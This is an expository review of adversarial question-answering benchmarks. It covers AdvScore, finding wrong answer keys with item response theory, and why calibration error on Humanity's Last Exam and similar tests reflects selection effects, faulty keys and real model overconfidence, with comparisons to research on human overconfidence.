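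Part of the gap between AdvQA and Bamboogle may come from who answered the questions. Eight teams of trivia experts and 165 crowdworkers answered AdvQA, but only crowdworkers answered Bamboogle. Asked who directed the highest-grossing film, one crowdworker wrote "No idea". Such answers lower Bamboogle's human score, and a trivia team would probably have known the director.

AdvQA's first place on AdvScore also calls for some caution because AdvQA's creators invented the measure. They told the writers that AdvScore would decide the prizes, which went up to $500, so the writers were working toward the same score that was then used to rank their dataset.

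AdvScore is less reliable for single questions than for whole datasets. One Bamboogle question asks for the founding date of the university where plutonium was discovered. People got it right 45% of the time and models 17%, but its AdvScore is −0.365. Sung and colleagues take such cases as evidence that raw success rates are misleading. A simpler explanation is that the formula gives each group a single skill level for the whole dataset and allows only positive discrimination. If the skilled models have a higher level than people, the formula must predict that they do better on every question, even one that most of them missed.

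### How tests lose their difficulty

Sung and colleagues also recalculated the scores for each year from 2020 to 2024, adding models as they came out. Trick Me had the highest score in 2020 and then fell sharply. The scores for FM2 and Bamboogle have been negative since 2022, and AdvQA's score declined least.

The start of these curves is uncertain because DPR is the only model from 2020. Also, AdvQA's writers worked in 2023 and could avoid tricks that had already stopped working, while Trick Me's writers had only the models of 2018 to work with.

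Akhtar and colleagues found that average saturation rises with a benchmark's age. Unlike a saturation index, AdvScore can also show when models overtake the people in the sample. The newest of the ten models date from 2024, so even AdvQA's score of 0.31 is out of date, and it would probably be negative if recalculated with models from late 2026.

### Finding wrong keys from the pattern of answers

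On a sound item, stronger test-takers do better. If the answer key is wrong, they may do worse, because they are more likely to give the correct answer and be marked wrong. According to *Annotation Error Detection* (Klie, Webber and Gurevych, 2022), Rodriguez and colleagues showed in 2021 that items with this reversed pattern tend to have annotation errors.

Truong and colleagues used a related signal, the correlation between each item and the rest of the test. If a test measures one ability, models that get one item right should be more likely to get any other right, so an item with a poor or negative correlation is suspect. Experts, including two medical professionals and a native speaker of Thai, reviewed the 50 most suspicious items from each of nine benchmarks. For some items, the question and answer key were sound, but the grading program was faulty and accepted "$7" while rejecting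 "$7.00".

The largest study of this kind is by Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*. They ran 114 models on about 21,000 items from seven benchmarks. Three were factual multiple-choice tests, and four asked which of several responses to a prompt was best. Their formula has two more parameters:

p = c + (d − c) / (1 + e^(−γ(β − θ)))

The floor c is roughly the chance of matching the key by guessing. The ceiling d is the chance that an extremely strong model matches the key, which should be close to 1. For each item, the program fitted the formula once with d set to 1 and once with d set to 0. It flagged the item if 0 fitted the answers better, because that meant models became less likely to match the key as they got stronger.

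It flagged 874 items. Among the top 200, 95% had wrong keys, leaving aside items with no single best answer. In one item, Marin and Nancy each eat 4 apples a day, and the question is how many they eat in 30 days. The correct answer is 240, but the key is 150 and 240 isn't among the options. The builders had copied the wrong key from GSM8K, an older test.

The 95% figure depends on GPT-5.4, which read other models' reasoning and then judged whether each answer key was wrong. Land and Bikel reviewed the strongest flags by hand and found GPT-5.4 accurate in many cases, though it sometimes marked a key as correct when either answer was acceptable. Removing GPT-5.4 from the 114 models barely changed the ranking of suspicious items, but that does not rule out mistakes that all the models share.

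Much simpler methods do almost as well. When items were ranked by how many of the ten strongest models missed them, 91.5% of the top 200 had wrong answer keys. The more complex method also needs many models. Of its top 100 flags, 98% had wrong keys with all 114 models, 90% with 29 and 71% with 7. Truong and colleagues recommend using 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations.

A question with a convincing wrong option can look like one with an incorrect answer key. The program flagged 6 of 165 questions from GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test whose answers two experts had confirmed. On these 6, weak models guessed almost at random and strong ones tended to choose the same plausible wrong option. People who write questions to fool strong models are trying to produce this pattern, so the method may raise more false alarms on adversarial benchmarks. Experts would still have to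 audit the flagged questions.

### When nobody gets an item right

If every test-taker misses an item, the answers contain no information about how well it separates strong test-takers from weak ones. A very hard question, an impossible one and one with a wrong answer key all look the same. Vania and colleagues found that about 16% of the NewsQA items were missed by all their models.

Land and Bikel removed such items before fitting the formula and read them instead. Every model except the specialised graders disagreed with the key on 27 items. Land and Bikel judged the key wrong on 22 of these and found no clear best answer on the other 5, so none was a sound but difficult item. A screen that required all these models to fail would therefore have kept only flawed items. However, these benchmarks were fairly easy for strong models, and an expert exam is likely to contain many more sound items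 that no model solves.

Human answers don't solve the problem for Humanity's Last Exam, because most people can't answer most of its questions. If people and models both almost always fail, the margin between them in AdvScore is close to zero whether or not the answer keys are right. Recruiting specialists would help, but each could answer only a small part of the exam, and a single skill level can't describe both a chemist and a classicist. *Position* (2025) questions whether a test made for people measures the same trait in a language model, and calls for tests designed for AI.

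Humanity's First Exam avoids this difficulty by using questions that most people can answer. On the harder exam, the human score depends on whether people are scored as a group or individually. Suppose that 100 specialists each answer 20 of the 25 questions in their own field correctly and none of the other 2,475. Together they score 80%, but each specialist alone scores 0.8%. A model that scores 50% would be well below the group's score but well above any individual's.

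## Measured overconfidence and what produces it

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) also tests how well models' stated confidence matches their accuracy. Models are prompted to give an explanation, an answer and a confidence score from 0% to 100%, and their confidence has been far higher than their accuracy. Some of that gap is real overconfidence, but choosing questions that models fail and errors in the answer key also widen it.

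### From confidence scores to calibration error

HLE's results use the root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error. A program sorts a model's answers into groups with similar confidence, then compares each group's average confidence with its accuracy:

RMS calibration error = √[ Σ (n_k / N) × (conf_k − acc_k)² ]

Here N is the number of answers, n_k is the number in group k, and conf_k and acc_k are that group's average confidence and accuracy. The table shows an invented example with 100 answers.

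| Average confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Gap in points | Share of answers × gap² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 15 | 30% | 60 | 1,800 |
| 60% | 30 | 6 | 20% | 40 | 480 |
| 20% | 20 | 4 | 20% | 0 | 0 |

The last column adds up to 2,280, and the square root of that is about 48 points. Many papers instead report the plain average of the gaps, called the expected calibration error (ECE), which is 42 here. The RMS version is higher because squaring gives large gaps more weight.

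Neither measure distinguishes overconfidence from underconfidence. This makes little difference on a very hard test, because a model that answers 3% of the questions correctly has almost no room to be underconfident.

### HLE's results

*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* gives these figures:

| Model | Used in the screen? | Accuracy | Calibration error | Average confidence, at most |
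|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 2.7% | 89 | 92% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Yes | 4.6% | 88 | 93% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Yes | 4.1% | 84 | 88% |
| o1 | Yes | 8.0% | 83 | 91% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | No | 7.8% | 75 | 83% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (text-only questions) | No | 8.5% | 73 | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 21.6% | 72 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | No | 25.3% | 50 | 75% |

The last column is an estimate. The RMS error is never smaller than the average gap between confidence and accuracy, so a model's average confidence can't be much higher than its accuracy plus its RMS error.

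The paper concludes that models often give wrong answers with high confidence and fail to recognize when a question is beyond them. It also mentions that the grader records 100% confidence whenever a model gives no score, which would inflate the error of a model that often omits one.

A model's calibration error can fall because it answers more questions correctly, even if it judges itself no better. Between Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the error fell by 16 points while accuracy rose by 17, so the newer model may have been just as confident as the older one. GPT-5 was more cautious than GPT-4o. Its average confidence was at most about 75%, while GPT-4o's must have been at least 76% to produce an error of 89.

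### A calibrated model on its own failures

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions with 80% confidence each and gets 800 right. It is perfectly calibrated. If a benchmark builder keeps only the 200 questions it missed, the same model has zero accuracy on them but still has 80% confidence, a gap of 80 points. The model could not have predicted which 200 it would miss.

The gap shrinks if the model's answers vary between attempts. If chance alone decided each answer, the model would get about 160 of the 200 right on a second attempt and would look calibrated again. Such variation did little to narrow the gap on HLE, because the four screening models in the table mostly repeated their failures.

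Selection also has less effect on models that took no part in the screen, because they make some different mistakes. Suppose three models each answer the 200 questions with 80% confidence, as they would ordinary questions:

| Model | Correct | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|
| The adversary, repeating its answers | 0 | 80 |
| Another calibrated model that misses half of the same questions | 100 | 30 |
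| A calibrated model whose mistakes are unrelated to the adversary's | 160 | 0 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 probably fall between the extremes. Their errors of 72 and 50 are therefore better evidence of overconfidence than GPT-4o's 89, although selection may have contributed to them too.

Even for GPT-4o, selection is unlikely to be the whole explanation. A calibrated model's average confidence on its failures can't be higher than its accuracy on the full set of questions. If GPT-4o were calibrated, its confidence of at least 76% would mean it had answered about three-quarters of the logged HLE attempts correctly. Nearly a fifth of the attempts stumped every model, so those that GPT-4o missed and another model solved could make up only about 5% of the total. That is hard to believe because one of the other models was o1, a much stronger reasoner.

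This is a rough argument, because the final questions are only some of those that GPT-4o missed. It also applies only to questions that people submitted to HLE. Contributors were looking for questions that a model would get wrong, so GPT-4o could have been overconfident about their submissions but well calibrated on ordinary questions.

### The same dispute about people

Psychologists have argued over whether tricky questions make people look overconfident. In a typical experiment, people say which of two cities, such as Hyderabad or Islamabad, is larger and how sure they are, from 50% for a guess to 100%. Their average confidence tends to exceed their accuracy, especially on harder questions. By the 1980s, researchers had tried to reduce overconfidence with rewards and warnings, without much success, and many considered it a basic flaw in human judgment.

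Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991), in *Probabilistic Mental Models*, proposed that people judge their knowledge well when the questions are a fair sample of a subject they know. Someone who doesn't remember two cities' populations can use a clue, such as which one has a team in the top football league. In West Germany in 1988/89, when only one of two large cities had such a team, that city was the larger one 91% of the time. A person who has picked up this pattern and chooses the city with the team with 91% confidence is calibrated across all such pairs.

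Now suppose a quiz writer has 100 of these pairs and uses only the 9 exceptions and 9 ordinary ones. The same person is still 91% confident but gets half of the questions right, and so looks overconfident by 41 points. A writer who prefers surprising questions can cause this without checking anyone's answers.

Peter Juslin made a similar case in 1994. Griffin and Tversky had already objected that fair samples of questions were also easier, and that people might look well calibrated for that reason alone. Other researchers then used difficult questions, found overconfidence again, and took this as a refutation.

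Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, replied that statistical effects alone can make people look more overconfident on hard questions. One reason is that the confidence scale starts at 50%, so a person who gets fewer than half right can't appear underconfident. Another is that scores vary by chance. Two people may both have a true accuracy of 75% and state 75% confidence. If one happens to get 70% right and the other 80%, the first looks overconfident by 5 points and the second underconfident by 5.

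When Juslin and colleagues reviewed earlier studies and corrected for these two problems, the link between difficulty and overconfidence almost disappeared. They also found that selected questions and fair samples gave different results even after accounting for difficulty. Juslin was defending his own side of the dispute, and the review covers only general-knowledge questions with two options. But the review supports the view that how researchers choose questions affects measured overconfidence, which is a reason for caution about HLE as well.

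### How much wrong keys add

An error in the answer key can make a model look overconfident when it is right. Zhai and colleagues measured calibration before and after they repaired HLE, which gives an idea of how large this effect is. The first column covers only the questions whose wording or answer they changed, and the second covers all the text-only questions.

| Model | Error on changed questions, before and after | Error on the whole set, before and after |
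|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59 → 27 | 40 → 32 |
| GPT-5.2 | 63 → 28 | 45 → 36 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70 → 39 | 55 → 46 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 70 → 28 | 56 → 46 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74 → 45 | 56 → 49 |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 79 → 44 | 66 → 57 |
| Grok 4.1 | 83 → 47 | 73 → 63 |

On the changed questions, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose by 38 points and its calibration error fell by 35, so the error fell because more of its answers were marked correct, not because it became less confident. On questions with faulty wording, models became 2 to 11 points more confident after the repair. Zhai and colleagues suggest that low confidence could help identify such questions. It would be less useful for finding wrong answer keys, because the model never sees them.

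Across the whole set, the repairs removed between an eighth and a fifth of each model's error. Faulty questions could account for more of the error than that, because Zhai and colleagues left 689 uncertain questions unrepaired, or for less, if the models that helped with the repairs led experts to accept some wrong answers.

Errors of 27 to 47 points remained even on the changed questions. Many of these questions had probably passed HLE's screen because their answer keys were wrong, not because they were hard, and none of the seven models had taken part in the screen. Selection and wrong keys therefore can't easily explain the remaining error, and real overconfidence probably accounts for much of it.

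### Guessing on AA-Omniscience

A test that nobody had screened for model failures would give cleaner evidence. AA-Omniscience, a set of 6,000 factual questions from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, is not such a test. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) report in *AA-Omniscience* that a GPT-5 agent wrote and filtered the questions. They also tested each question on models from many labs to keep the set difficult, though they don't give the exact rule.

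The prompt tells models that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. The benchmark then measures how often they guess anyway:

hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong + partly correct + declined)

Correct answers don't enter the formula for the hallucination rate, so a failure screen probably distorts it less than it distorts accuracy. But a high rate doesn't prove that a model is overconfident. A calibrated model that is 80% sure of each of 100 answers might sensibly answer them all. It would get about 20 wrong and decline none, so its hallucination rate would be 100%.

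Comparing right and wrong answers is more informative. At launch, GPT-5 at its high setting got 39% of the questions right and had a hallucination rate of 81%, which means it answered about 49% of all the questions incorrectly. Only three of the 36 models Jackson and colleagues tested gave more right answers than wrong ones. A calibrated model that answered only when it was more likely than not to be right would also give more right answers than wrong ones.

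The rate varies widely among newer models. Artificial Analysis reported 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026). In *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026), it reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. Argon's result shows that a model can decline nearly every question it would otherwise get wrong, so the test's difficulty doesn't force models to guess. It also suggests that few of the answer keys are wrong, because a confident, correct answer that a faulty key marked wrong would count as a guess.

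### Confidence in a model's own answers

MMLU is better suited than adversarial benchmarks to measuring real overconfidence, because its builders did not filter for questions that current models failed. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) used it to test six open models before and after instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*.

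Tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 points on average but also raised the calibration error (ECE) by 13 points. Formatting the questions as a chat raised the error by almost 3 more points. For Gemma 3 27B, tuning and the chat format together raised accuracy from 73% to 74% and the error from 10 to 25 points. The questions and answer keys were the same throughout, so neither can explain the increase. These errors aren't comparable with HLE's because they cover the model's confidence in all four options, not just the one it chose.

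The researchers also asked the tuned models how confident they were in each of the four options separately. Since only one option is correct, the four figures should add up to about 100%. When the prompt presented each option as the model's own answer, their sum averaged between 198% and 315%, depending on how the researchers asked. This is strong evidence of overconfidence because it doesn't depend on the answer key.

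The totals fell to between 135% and 243% when the prompt presented the same options as a user's answers. Models were on average 16 to 27 points more confident in an answer framed as their own, whether or not it was correct. The effect varied a lot, and for Llama 3.1 70B it was only about 2 points when the model stated its confidence in numbers or words. GPT-5.2 was 8 to 22 points more confident in answers framed as its own. The pattern also appeared on mathematics problems, on TruthfulQA and on MMLU questions without answer options.

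Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues think a model gives an answer high confidence because the answer appears to be its own. They recommend presenting the answer as a user's before asking the model for a confidence score. HLE's prompt instead asks for the answer and the confidence score in a single response. Its calibration errors might therefore have been lower if its builders had used the recommended method, although people who use a chatbot normally see its confidence in its own answers.

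### People and models on the same quiz questions

*GRACE* (Sung, Fleisig and colleagues, 2025) compared models directly with people on 243 quiz questions. (Yoo Yeon Sung also led the AdvScore study.) The questions follow the Quizbowl format, so the moment when a player buzzes in shows how confident they are. Seventeen human teams and three models (GPT-4o, GPT-4 and Mistral 7B) played 93 matches.

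For most of each question, the best models were more likely to have the correct answer than three-quarters of the human teams. Yet those teams were generally better at buzzing when they were right and waiting when they were wrong. In a separate session, fifteen players gave a guess after every clue and said whether they would buzz. Players with a correct guess were usually more than 50% likely to buzz, compared with less than 45% for models. Models were usually more likely than players to buzz with a wrong guess.

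The study also introduces CalScore, which measures a model's error on each question:

CalScore = 1 − r( average of (1 − h) × g × c )

At each clue, h is the share of human buzzes so far that were correct, g is 1 for a correct model guess and −1 for a wrong one, and c is the model's confidence. The function r rescales the result to run from 0 to 1. CalScore penalizes confident mistakes more if they come before people know the answer, when a user would be less likely to notice them. But it partly measures accuracy. Even without the adjustment for human performance, a model that is right half the time and always states 50% confidence would score about 0.5, although it is perfectly calibrated.

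The clues may have favored people. The writers could see GPT-3.5's guesses, and their instructions encouraged clues that led it to a confident wrong answer. Nobody looked for clues that would mislead people in the same way, and editors checked that the questions were clear to human players. Sung and colleagues also used ordinary quiz questions to set how confident each model had to be before it buzzed. People, however, could adapt to the harder questions during the tournament.

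Some of the models' mistakes were too strange to be explained by a misleading clue. When the answer was Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations*, models guessed "Fermat's Little Theorem" and *The Lion, the Witch and the Wardrobe*. No human player gave an answer so far off. All three models date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may compare differently with people. A fairer comparison would include questions that weren't written to fool a model.
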